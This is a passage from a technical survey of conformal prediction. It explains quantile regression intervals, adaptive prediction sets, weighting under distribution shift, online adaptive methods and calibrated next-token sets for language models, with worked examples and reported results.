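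Ordinary CQR does not control how misses are split between the two ends of the interval. This matters to someone with a flight to catch, for example, who cares only about journeys that take longer than the upper limit. Romano and colleagues therefore also calibrate each end separately, with its own scores and a miscoverage level of α/2. When α is 0.1, this guarantees that the probability of a miss on each side is at most 5%. Separate calibration increased the average interval length for neural networks from 1.40 to 1.58.

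### When coverage becomes even

How evenly CQR's coverage is spread across inputs depends mostly on how accurate its quantile estimates are. Sesia and Candès proved that, under some technical conditions, coverage approaches the target for nearly all inputs if the estimates converge to the true quantiles as the data grow. Fixed-width intervals generally do not achieve this when some inputs are noisier than others, no matter how good the model is.

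Isaev, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration*, derived a limit for finite amounts of data. They take the gap between actual and target coverage at each input, ignore its sign so that overcoverage cannot cancel undercoverage, and average it over all inputs. For a share 1 − δ of training and calibration sets, this average gap is at most

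4με + √(ln(4/δ) / 2n) + 2/n,

where ε is a limit on the average error of each estimated quantile, μ is the highest probability density of the answers, and n is the number of calibration cases. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the last two terms come to about 4.5 percentage points. Further calibration data would reduce them but leave the first term as it is. The limit can be very loose: in the travel example the first term alone is 90 points, while the actual average gap is 10. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) has a limit of similar form for the coverage at a single input.

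High coverage targets need more training data as well as more calibration data. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives an upper bound on how far CQR's interval lengths are from the ideal when the true quantiles are linear functions of the input. The bound includes a term proportional to 1/(α²N), where N is the number of training cases, so going from 90% to 99% coverage multiplies that term by 100. Sesia and Candès found that training on 70% to 90% of a fixed amount of data and calibrating on the rest was a reasonable compromise on their datasets.

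Users can also test whether coverage is uneven. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a classifier to predict from the input whether the prediction set will contain the correct answer. If the classifier does better than always predicting a 90% chance, coverage must vary between inputs. In the travel example, the classifier would only need to tell trains from cars.

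### Adaptive prediction sets

Classification has a similar problem when the score is one minus the probability of the correct class. Here are a classifier's probabilities for two photographs, with running totals from the most probable class downwards:

| Class | Photo A | Running total | Photo B | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.980 |
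| Wolf | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| Cat | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.996 |
| Rabbit | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 1.000 |

Assume for now that these probabilities are correct. The simple score gives every photo the same cut-off, say 0.2. The set for photo A is then fox and dog, with 70% coverage, and the set for photo B is fox alone, with 96%. If about three-quarters of all photos resemble B and the rest resemble A, marginal coverage is about 90%, but the harder photos get only 70%.

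*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) uses the running total as the score instead. If photo A shows a wolf, the wolf's score is 0.85. With a threshold of 0.9, the set for A contains fox, dog and wolf, which gives 85% coverage, and adding the cat would raise it to 95%. To get exactly 90%, the method counts only a random fraction u of the last class's probability. The cat's score becomes 0.85 + 0.10u, which is at most 0.9 half the time, so the cat joins the set that often and coverage is 90%. For photo B, the fox's score is 0.96u, so the set contains only the fox about 94% of the time and is empty otherwise, and coverage is again 90%.

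This works because, when the probabilities are correct, the score of the correct class is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for every photo, so one threshold gives every photo the same coverage. Real classifiers' probabilities are not correct, and calibration compensates for this on average. An overconfident classifier might need a threshold of 0.93 to reach 90% coverage, and the set for A would then include the cat 80% of the time.

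Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version without randomness that always includes the class at which the running total reaches the threshold. It never returns an empty set, but its sets are larger than necessary for the target coverage.

Romano and colleagues checked how even the coverage was by searching for the slice of the input space, containing at least 10% of cases, where coverage was worst, and then measuring coverage there on separate test data. On a dataset of protein levels in mice with eight classes, a neural network had 83% coverage in the worst slice with the simple score and 89% with adaptive prediction sets. The average size of the sets that contained the correct class rose from 1.00 to 1.11. With a random forest, coverage rose from 80% to 86% and the average size from 1.22 to 1.54.

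Adaptive prediction sets can become very large when there are many classes. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the ResNet-152 network, the sets contained 10.4 classes on average, although always listing the two or three most probable classes would have achieved the same 90% coverage. The researchers attribute the large sets to the hundreds of classes with tiny probabilities, whose order is mostly noise. When the correct class is far down the list, the probabilities added up to that point total nearly 1, and a few such cases are enough to raise the threshold.

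Coverage was also uneven, at 88% for sets with at most one class and 97% for sets with more than 100. If it were 90% for every photo, it would be 90% among photos with sets of any given size.

Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the score for each place a class ranks below a chosen position. This reduced the average set to 2.11 classes while keeping 90% coverage. A light penalty also made coverage more even, but a heavy one made the sets for hard photos too small. In one setting, coverage was only 71% for sets of seven to ten classes. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (Boman, 2026) describes a later score that uses only the highest probability and the ranks of the other classes.

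### The same guarantee as before

CQR and adaptive prediction sets change only the score, so the guarantee is still marginal and requires exchangeable data. Romano and colleagues warn that their sets may not have the right coverage for time series.

A good score cannot replace calibration data from the population being predicted. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated their experiment on ImageNet-V2, a different collection of photographs with the same classes. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, but coverage was again 90% because they recalibrated with 5,000 photographs from the new collection. The average size of the penalised sets rose from 2.11 classes to 5.69.

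## 2019–2022: corrections for data that have shifted or drift

Recalibrating on labelled cases from the new population restores coverage, but such labels are often expensive or arrive too late. Between 2019 and 2022, statisticians developed several ways to keep using old calibration cases. They can weight the cases to resemble the new inputs, give less weight to cases that are probably out of date, or adjust the miscoverage level as they learn whether each prediction set contained the true value.

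### Weighting by the likelihood ratio

Suppose the travel app moves to a city where 80% of journeys are by car instead of 50%. Errors are still at most 2 minutes for trains and 10 for cars, so the old threshold of 8 minutes now gives 84% coverage instead of 90%. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the relation between input and correct answer the same.

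Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for it with the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how much more probable the input x is under the new distribution than under the old. For a car journey it is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and for a train journey 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The procedure is:

1. Compute the calibration scores as usual.
2. Give each calibration case the weight w(xᵢ), and the new case the weight w(x).
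3. Divide each weight by the total, which gives pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).
4. Go through the calibration scores from the smallest upwards, adding up the pᵢ, and take as the threshold the score at which the sum reaches 1 − α. If it never does, the threshold is infinite.

The total in step 3 includes the new case's weight, but the sum in step 4 does not, because the new score is not yet known. With equal weights, the rule picks the same score as split conformal prediction. In the new city, a large calibration set gives a threshold of 8.75 minutes. This covers all the trains and 87.5% of the cars, so overall coverage is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.9.

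The proof again assumes that we know the values but not their order. Suppose that, of one journey from the old city and one from the new, one is by train and the other by car. The old journey is by train and the new one by car with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the reverse has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The car journey is therefore the new one with probability 0.4/0.5 = 80%, rather than the 50% it would be if the two were exchangeable. This equals the car's share of the total weight, 1.6/(1.6 + 0.4). In general, given all n + 1 values but not their order, value i is the new case with probability pᵢ. The new score then exceeds the weighted threshold with probability at most α, and averaging over all possible collections of values gives coverage of at least 1 − α.

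Tibshirani and colleagues call data weighted exchangeable if their joint density has the form

f(z₁, …, zₘ) = w₁(z₁) · … · wₘ(zₘ) · g(z₁, …, zₘ),

where g stays the same under every reordering. Ordinary exchangeability is the special case in which every weight function equals 1. The exchangeable unit is still a single case, but the guarantee now applies to cases from the new population. Unlike the unweighted guarantee, it has no simple upper limit, because one case can hold a large share of the total weight.

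### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, predicting the sound level from five inputs such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter with a target coverage of 90%, and tested on the remaining half. They created a shifted test set by resampling the test half so that low frequencies and high values of one other input came up more often.

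| Test cases | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True likelihood ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Ratio estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Ratio estimated by random forests | 91.0% |

They estimated the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish the calibration inputs from the shifted ones. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being shifted, its estimated weight is p/(1 − p). This differs from the true ratio by a constant factor, which cancels in step 3. Training the classifier requires many shifted inputs but none of their labels.

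The random forests sometimes estimated the probability p that an input came from the shifted group as 1, which made the input's weight infinite. This happened in about 2% of cases, so the researchers kept p between 0.01 and 0.99. Even then, some intervals were much longer than those from logistic regression, which had an easy task because the artificial shift had exactly the form it assumes. The experiment is also a mild test because each input has only five variables. Estimating a ratio for photographs with thousands of pixels is much harder.

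### Effective sample size

In the airfoil experiment, coverage varied more from split to split with weights than it did without a shift. When a few cases have most of the weight, the threshold depends mainly on them. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

n_eff = n (E w)² / E(w²),

where E denotes the average over the calibration distribution. In the travel example, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36, so 1,000 calibration journeys are worth about 735. If one case in ten had a weight of 10 and the rest had 0, 1,000 cases would be worth only 100.

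Tibshirani and colleagues checked the formula by running the unweighted method on unshifted test cases, using only n_eff calibration cases. Coverage varied by nearly the same amount as with weights, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

The formula is a rule of thumb and can be too optimistic. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the new one. Its members have a weight of about 21 and everyone else about 0.99. The formula treats 1,000 calibration cases as equivalent to about 830. But if the subgroup's members also have the highest scores, the threshold depends on just the few cases with large weights. Pournaderi shows that the worst case depends on the average weight among the share α of the new population where the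 weights are largest. For α = 0.05 that average is 5.2, which makes 1,000 cases equivalent to about 190.

An older method randomly discards calibration cases, instead of weighting them, so that the rest resemble the new population. It would keep only about 48 of the 1,000 cases, because each case's chance of being kept is its weight divided by the largest weight.

Large weights can also make a prediction set useless. If the new case belongs to the subgroup and all 100 calibration cases come from outside it, the new case's share of the total weight is 21/(99 + 21) = 17.5%. The calibration weights then add up to only 82.5%, short of the required 90%, so the prediction set contains every possible answer. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) notes that such large weights don't invalidate the guarantee, since an infinite threshold always covers the answer.

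### When the weights are valid

The guarantee is exact only when the weights use the true likelihood ratio. When the weights are estimated, coverage falls by at most half their average absolute error, according to a result by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès that Pournaderi cites. Ignoring the shift in the travel example means setting every weight to 1. The average error is then 0.6, so the limit on the loss is 30 percentage points, compared with an actual loss of 6. In practice, users cannot calculate this limit because it depends on the true ratio. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes how coverage behaves in large samples when the weights are estimated, and derives a statistical check of the covariate-shift assumption.

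Every input that can occur in the new population must also be possible in the calibration population. If the new city has ferries and the old one had none, the calibration journeys provide no information about ferry delays, and no finite weight can make up for that. Limiting extreme weights, as in the airfoil experiment, keeps the intervals finite but gives up the exact guarantee.

Reweighting requires the relation between input and answer to stay the same. If roadworks in the new city make cars up to 20 minutes late, reweighting old car journeys cannot account for the delays, because none of those journeys was ever that late. Eye2Gene's patients in Tokyo may present a different problem, label shift, in which the mix of genes differs between clinics but each gene produces the same kind of scan everywhere. For label shift, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the likelihood ratio of the labels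 instead of the inputs.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard method also requires the new distribution to be fixed in advance. The distribution cannot depend on the calibration data, as it does when a system uses those data to choose what to examine next. For generated text, the ratio for a whole text is a product with one factor per token, so it can become extremely large or small.

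### Fixed weights and a limit on the loss

Often nobody knows how the data have changed, but recent cases are probably more relevant than old ones. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) lets the user choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data. The new case has weight 1. A common choice is ρ to the power of the case's age, with ρ slightly below 1. With ρ = 0.99, yesterday's case has weight 0.99 and one from 100 days ago has weight 0.37.

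The threshold is a weighted quantile as before. For data of any kind, coverage satisfies

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(R, Rⁱ), with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

Here R is the list of all n + 1 scores in order, and Rⁱ is the list after calibration case i and the new case swap places. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions, 0.1 for a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

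If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases does not change the distribution of the list, so every distance is 0 and the full guarantee holds for any fixed weights. The limit also applies to ordinary split conformal prediction, where all the weights are 1. The yearly measurements from the first section, each higher than all the earlier ones, are an extreme example. Swapping year 10 with an earlier year produces a list that could never have occurred, so all nine distances are 1. Each year has a normalised weight of 1/10, so the formula gives coverage of at least 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0, which matches the actual coverage of zero.

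For independent cases, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case, with the factor of 2 because a swap changes the list in two places. In the travel example, the distance between a journey in the old city and one in the new is 0.3, so this version guarantees only about 30% coverage for the unweighted method, although its actual coverage is 84%.

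### How the swap argument works

A position in the list is strange if its score exceeds the weighted quantile of the whole list at level 1 − α. By the definition of a quantile, the strange positions together have at most a share α of the total weight. Barber and colleagues pick a position K at random, where position i has probability w̃ᵢ and the new case's own position has the remaining probability, and swap the new case into it. They show that whenever the prediction set misses the correct answer, position K is strange in the swapped list.

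If swaps don't change the distribution, the probability of picking a strange position is the average total weight of the strange positions, which is at most α. If they do change it, a swap with position i can raise the probability that i is strange by at most the total variation distance. The sum in the formula adds up these increases, each multiplied by the probability of picking i.

This argument requires K to be independent of the data, so the weights cannot depend on the data. Suppose there are 19 exchangeable calibration scores, and the nine smallest get weight 1 while the rest get 0. After normalisation, those nine scores and the test point have weight 1/10 each, so the threshold for 90% coverage is the ninth smallest score. By the rank proof, the actual coverage is 9/20, or 45%, even though every total variation distance is zero.

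Covariate-shift weights depend on the inputs, but they have a separate proof that uses the exact likelihood ratio. Barber and colleagues also describe a version of their limit for data-dependent weights, but it replaces each distance with one between distributions conditional on the weights, which is even harder to evaluate. In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) weight calibration tokens by their similarity to the current context and acknowledge that this departs from the assumptions of the original proof.

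### What the user has to know

Users can seldom compute the limit on lost coverage. Each distance compares the distributions of two full lists of scores, but the user has only one list, which lacks the new score. Ulmer and colleagues call the term hard to estimate or bound. Calculating a figure requires an assumption about how the data change.

Barber and colleagues work out two such cases for independent data, with each data point weighted by ρ raised to the power of its age. If the distribution drifts so that the distance between the distributions of the new data point and an earlier one grows by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is 2 percentage points. If the distribution changed suddenly k steps ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With the same ρ, this bound is 37 points after 100 steps and about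 5 points after 300.

A smaller ρ makes both limits smaller, but it also reduces the effective sample size. Over a long record, the effective sample size is about 199 for ρ = 0.99 and 19 for ρ = 0.9. The total weight of past cases stays below ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 99 for ρ = 0.99, so the new case, with a weight of 1, always has more than 1% of the total. A target of 99% coverage then produces infinite intervals, however many years of data are available. Setting the weight of every past case to 0 removes any loss of coverage but makes every interval infinite.

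The distances apply to scores, which can be nearly exchangeable even when the inputs are not. Barber and colleagues give an example where each input depends on the one before it, so a swap is easy to detect in the raw data. But a linear regression explains the answers well, leaving errors that are mostly independent noise. With enough data, swapping two of these errors makes almost no difference.

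They compared ordinary full conformal prediction with two weighted versions on simulated data and real electricity data. All three methods used linear regression and aimed for 90% coverage. Both weighted versions used ρ = 0.99 for the threshold, and one also gave recent cases more weight when fitting the regression. The electricity data record transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. Average interval widths are in brackets, and their units differ between the simulations and the electricity data.

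| Data | Unweighted | Weighted threshold | Weighted threshold and regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no change | 90.0% (3.31) | 90.7% (3.39) | 90.7% (3.42) |
| Simulated, two sudden changes | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
| Simulated, gradual drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% (0.639) | 90.8% (0.652) | 90.8% (0.663) |

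Shuffling the electricity records makes them exchangeable, and the unweighted method then reaches its target coverage. With the records in their original order, its coverage fell for a long period in the middle, when transfers were harder to predict. Weighting the threshold recovered most of the lost coverage by widening the intervals. Weighting the regression as well made the intervals narrower than the unweighted method's, because a model fitted mainly to recent data predicts better.

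Fixed weights were less successful with votes in the 2020 US presidential election. Barber and colleagues used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties elsewhere. They gave more weight to counties whose populations had resembled the target county's in 2016, and chose the weights so that the effective sample size was 100. Against a target of 90%, coverage was 74.3% without weights, 82.0% with a weighted threshold, and 84.0% with a weighted regression as well. No one could have known how far coverage fell short before the western counties reported.

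### Adjusting after every hit or miss

If the correct answers do arrive one after another, the user can correct the prediction sets without knowing why they fail. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miscoverage level α with a working level αₜ that changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set at step t missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size the user chooses. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers the working level by 0.9γ, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.1γ. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working level is stable when one set in ten misses. If the working level falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty.

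Adding up the updates over T steps gives

αₜ at step T + 1 = α₁ + γ · (Tα − number of misses),

and therefore

average error − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (Tγ).

The working level can never move far from the range between 0 and 1. Once it is below 0, the next set cannot miss, so the level goes up again. Once it is above 1, the next set must miss, so the level comes down. A single step changes it by less than γ, so it always lies between −γ and 1 + γ. It follows that

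|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

This derivation doesn't use probability, so it holds for every sequence of data, including one chosen by an adversary, and doesn't require any unit to be exchangeable.

With α = α₁ = 0.1, 500 steps and γ = 0.005, the limit is 0.905/2.5 = 0.362, which guarantees only that the average error rate is at most 46.2%. With γ = 0.05, the limit is 0.95/25 = 0.038, so the average error rate is between 6.2% and 13.8%. Guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 steps with the smaller step size and 1,900 with the larger.

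A large step size makes the prediction sets erratic. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take the working level from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next set contains every possible answer. With γ = 0.005, that would take 23 misses in a row. Gibbs and Candès show, under a simplified model of the shift, that the best step size is proportional to the square root of how much the ideal working level typically changes between steps, which users don't know. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds that much of the earlier theory assumes a fixed set of reference scores, although users would want to update it with recent data under a shift.

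In experiments, the method did much better than its worst-case limit. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with γ = 0.005 and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. They show results for four stocks on which a fixed α had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed as close to 90% as one would expect if each day's set had an independent 10% chance of missing. The method also performed well on the other eight stocks.

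The choice of score still mattered. The successful version divided each error by the predicted volatility. Without that division, typical scores rose and fell with the market, and coverage moved much further from the target.

Gibbs and Candès also predicted county vote totals in the 2020 election, ordering the counties by time zone from east to west. A fixed α lost coverage whenever the count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive method stayed near 90%. The adaptive method could update its forecasts as each western county reported, whereas Barber and colleagues forecast from the Eastern time zone alone.

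### An average over time

The limit applies to the whole sequence of steps, so it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage at any particular step. Suppose we apply adaptive conformal inference to the yearly measurements that always exceed all earlier ones, again with the measurement itself as the score. Every finite threshold is too low, so the method misses until the working level falls below 0. It then returns every possible answer for several years, until enough hits have raised the level for it to use a finite threshold and miss again. In the long run, nine sets in ten contain every possible answer and one in ten misses the true one, so the average error is exactly on target even though the sets provide no information.

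A predictor can achieve the same average coverage without looking at the data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a baseline, the "trivial predictor", that alternates between full and empty sets in a fixed cycle and meets its target exactly at the end of every cycle. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) therefore argues for also measuring how far coverage is from the target at each step.

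Stricter requirements on the long-run average error make it harder to keep coverage steady at each step. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) considers methods whose average error must be within order T^(−β) of the target for any sequence of data. If β is at most 1/2, a method can meet this requirement and still match split conformal prediction at each step when the data are independent draws from one distribution. If β is larger, coverage can swing back and forth even on such data. With a fixed step size, the limit derived above shrinks in proportion to 1/T, which corresponds to β = 1.

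Reducing the step size over time makes the method steadier. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) adjusts the threshold directly, by an amount ηₜ that may shrink from step to step. If all scores lie between 0 and B, the long-run coverage differs from the target by at most

(B + η₁) / (η_T · T).

With steps proportional to 1/√t, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, which corresponds to β = 1/2. But because the steps shrink, the method responds slowly to changes in the data late in the sequence.

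### The need for the true answer

Adaptive conformal inference cannot update the working level until it is known whether the last set contained the true answer. Stock prices and vote counts arrive on their own, but a medical diagnosis may take months or never be confirmed. Gibbs and Candès list answers that arrive late or in large batches as open problems.

Later work relaxes this requirement without removing it. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) lets the system either produce a prediction set or ask for the correct answer at each step, and aims to control both coverage and the number of questions. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) obtains a long-run coverage guarantee from partial information about the answers.

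Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need exchangeable tokens, but in text generation it would need the correct next token after every token the model writes. There is usually no such label once the model continues from its own prefix.

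## 2023–2025: prediction sets for the next token

Choosing the next token is a classification problem with very many classes. Any human-written text supplies labeled cases, in which each token is the correct answer and the text before it is the input. Researchers could therefore apply split conformal prediction to language models almost unchanged.

Dey, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested an early version in *Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction*. They hid one randomly chosen word in each sentence of the Brown Corpus, a collection of 500 English documents, and predicted it with BERT, a Google model that reads the words on both sides of a gap. They calibrated the prediction sets on about 1,300 sentences. Because they split the sentences at random and hid only one word in each, the sentences with gaps were exchangeable. With a target of 90%, coverage was 89.8%,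 and the average set contained 44 of BERT's 30,522 tokens. The average set grew to 177 tokens with a 95% target and shrank to fewer than four with a 75% target.

Dey and colleagues also tried the method on a transcript in which speech recognition software had failed to recognise two adjacent words, "followed them". The 75% prediction sets missed both. When the researchers restored either word, the set for the other contained the right answer. The calibration sentences each had only one gap, so a sentence with two gaps was not exchangeable with them.

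### Calibrating nucleus sampling

A model that writes from left to right predicts each token using only the text before it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, asked whether nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the correct token 90% of the time for such models. They tested OPT models, which Meta released in 2022, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They ran the models on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia and obtained 245,923 sets of next-token probabilities, each with a known correct token.

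Their score is the running total from adaptive prediction sets, without the random fraction. The threshold becomes the p in nucleus sampling, so if a 90% target gives a threshold of 0.95, the program samples with p = 0.95.

They also calibrated separate thresholds for different levels of entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. They sorted the cases by entropy and divided them into ten groups of equal size, each with its own threshold. During generation, the program computes the entropy at every step and uses the threshold for the corresponding group.

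When Ravfogel and colleagues calibrated all the cases together, the threshold was above the target at every target they tried. They interpret this as overconfidence, and found that it grew moderately with model size. In the separate groups, overconfidence was greatest where entropy was lowest, which is where the models seemed most certain. In particular, the models put too much probability on a few function words.

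Part of this result comes from the score itself. Suppose a model always gives its most probable token a probability of 95%, and that token is correct 95% of the time. The correct token's score is then 0.95 in 95% of cases, so a 90% target gives a threshold of 0.95, and the model looks overconfident even though its confidence is exactly right. The effect is strongest at low entropy, where a single token has most of the probability.

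A more direct test is to count how often the ordinary nucleus contains the correct token. Ulmer and colleagues later did this for two OPT models on web text, with p = 0.9. The figure was 89.1% for the 350-million-parameter model and 89.5% for the 1.3-billion-parameter one. Accurate probabilities would give at least 90%, since the probabilities of the tokens in the nucleus add up to at least 0.9. The models were therefore slightly overconfident on average. An average can hide variation, however, and Ravfogel and colleagues found that coverage varied considerably with entropy.

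### Dependence between tokens

The tokens of a sentence are not exchangeable, because their order matters. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it reduces coverage only slightly. They cite *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022), which extends the coverage guarantee, in a slightly weaker form, to sequences that are stationary and β-mixing. A sequence is stationary if its statistical properties are the same throughout, and β-mixing if parts that are far apart are nearly independent.

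The penalty depends on how quickly the dependence fades. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order of a sum of terms of the form

√(τ/n) + 2β(τ),

where n is the number of calibration cases and β(τ) measures the dependence that remains between parts of the sequence τ steps apart. One can choose whichever τ gives the smallest total. If dependence between tokens vanished after 200 steps, the first term would be about 3 percentage points for Ravfogel and colleagues' 245,923 tokens. If it lasted for 10,000 steps, that term would be about 20 points.

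Ravfogel and colleagues relied on a 2018 finding that an older kind of language model, the LSTM, used only about the last 200 words. They thought it reasonable to assume that human language and newer models also mix, but did not measure how fast text mixes.

Later measurements make fast mixing look doubtful. *L²M* (2025) found that the information shared by two adjacent stretches of text grows as a power of their length. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, gave four open models increasingly long passages of preceding text from long documents. Every doubling they tested improved the predictions, and the improvement shrank only gradually. A source in which each word depends only on a fixed number of preceding words could not produce this pattern. But neither study measured β(τ), and long-range dependence in the text may have little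 effect on the scores.

The theorem also fits next-token prediction poorly. According to *Predictive inference for time series* (2025), the theorem's limit applies to memoryless scores, whereas a next-token score depends on the whole prefix.

Ravfogel and colleagues have better evidence from repeating the calibration with only one random token from each sentence. This made the cases nearly independent, and the thresholds were similar. It left about 1,000 tokens in each entropy group, enough to keep coverage within a percentage point or two of the target. Each calibration case was then a sentence with one randomly chosen token, much as in Dey and colleagues' experiment, so the usual guarantee applies to a random token from a new Wikipedia sentence. Dependence between the tokens of human text therefore seems to have affected the thresholds little.

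### Calibrating on similar contexts

Two prefixes can have the same entropy and nothing else in common. Ulmer and colleagues objected to calibrating on unrelated passages and instead looked for calibration tokens whose context resembled the current one. To compare contexts they used the model's hidden state, the list of numbers into which it has converted the text so far. Their method works as follows:

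1. Run the model on the calibration text with reference prefixes, and store the hidden state and nonconformity score at every position.
2. At each step of generation, find the 100 stored hidden states closest to the current one.
3. Give each of these neighbours the weight exp(−d²/T), where d is its distance from the current state and T is a scale chosen in advance.
4. Take the weighted quantile of the neighbours' scores as the threshold, with a weight of 1 for the new case.
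5. Put the most probable tokens into the prediction set until their total probability reaches the threshold, and draw the next token from that set.

For a 90% target, the neighbours' weights must add up to at least 9, or the new case will have more than 10% of the total weight and the set will contain the whole vocabulary. If T is very small, nearly all the weights are close to 0, so the set contains the whole vocabulary very often. If T is very large, all the weights are close to 1 and the distances no longer matter. Ulmer and colleagues adjusted T on calibration data until coverage was close to the target.

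They tested the method on OPT and on M2M100, a translation model from Meta. The table shows coverage for a target of 90%, followed in brackets by the average size of the prediction sets as a share of the vocabulary.

| Model and task | Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | Entropy groups | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 (400 million parameters), German to English | 92.1% (48%) | 99.5% (94%) | 83.3% (17%) |
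| M2M100 (1.2 billion), German to English | 83.4% (38%) | 99.9% (99%) | 88.7% (25%) |
| OPT (350 million), web text | 89.1% (5%) | 99.1% (90%) | 94.3% (17%) |
| OPT (1.3 billion), web text | 89.5% (5%) | 99.1% (88%) | 95.4% (20%) |

The nearest-neighbour sets were far smaller than those from entropy groups, but for translation their coverage fell short of the target, by almost 7 points with the smaller model. The sets were still large, since M2M100's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and an average of 17% is roughly 22,000, although a minority of huge sets accounts for much of that average. For OPT, ordinary nucleus sampling, which uses no calibration, came closest to 90% coverage and had the smallest sets.

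The advantage of nearest neighbours over nucleus sampling was more even coverage. Ulmer and colleagues sorted the prediction sets by size into 75 groups and recorded the lowest coverage in any group. For the smaller M2M100 model translating from German, it was 60% with nearest neighbours and 25% with nucleus sampling. For the smaller OPT model, the figures were 80% and 71%.

Coverage of 99.5% for entropy groups, with nearly the whole vocabulary in each set, suggests that something went wrong. Standard calibration on exchangeable cases should give coverage close to 90% unless many scores are tied. Ulmer and colleagues attribute the high coverage to the unrelated passages, but those alone would not push average coverage so far above the target. Ties may be part of the explanation, since a threshold of 1 admits every token.

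The nearest-neighbour results also varied with the settings. In a further experiment with the smaller M2M100 model, a 90% target and 100 neighbours, coverage was 94.4% for German and 74.5% for Japanese, compared with 83.3% and 84.7% in the main results. With a 50% target, coverage was 61% for German and 27% for Japanese. Such large misses in both directions indicate that the method did not control coverage.

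The theorem behind the method does not rule out such misses. Barber and colleagues' limit includes a total variation term that is unknown here, so no measured coverage could contradict it. Ulmer and colleagues admit that the proof does not cover their data-dependent weights, but they consider the limit useful given their results.

The method also has two practical obstacles, which Ulmer (2024) notes in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*. Searching for neighbours at every step slows generation, and the method needs access to hidden states, which companies do not provide when they offer a model only through an online interface.

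### Effect on the generated text

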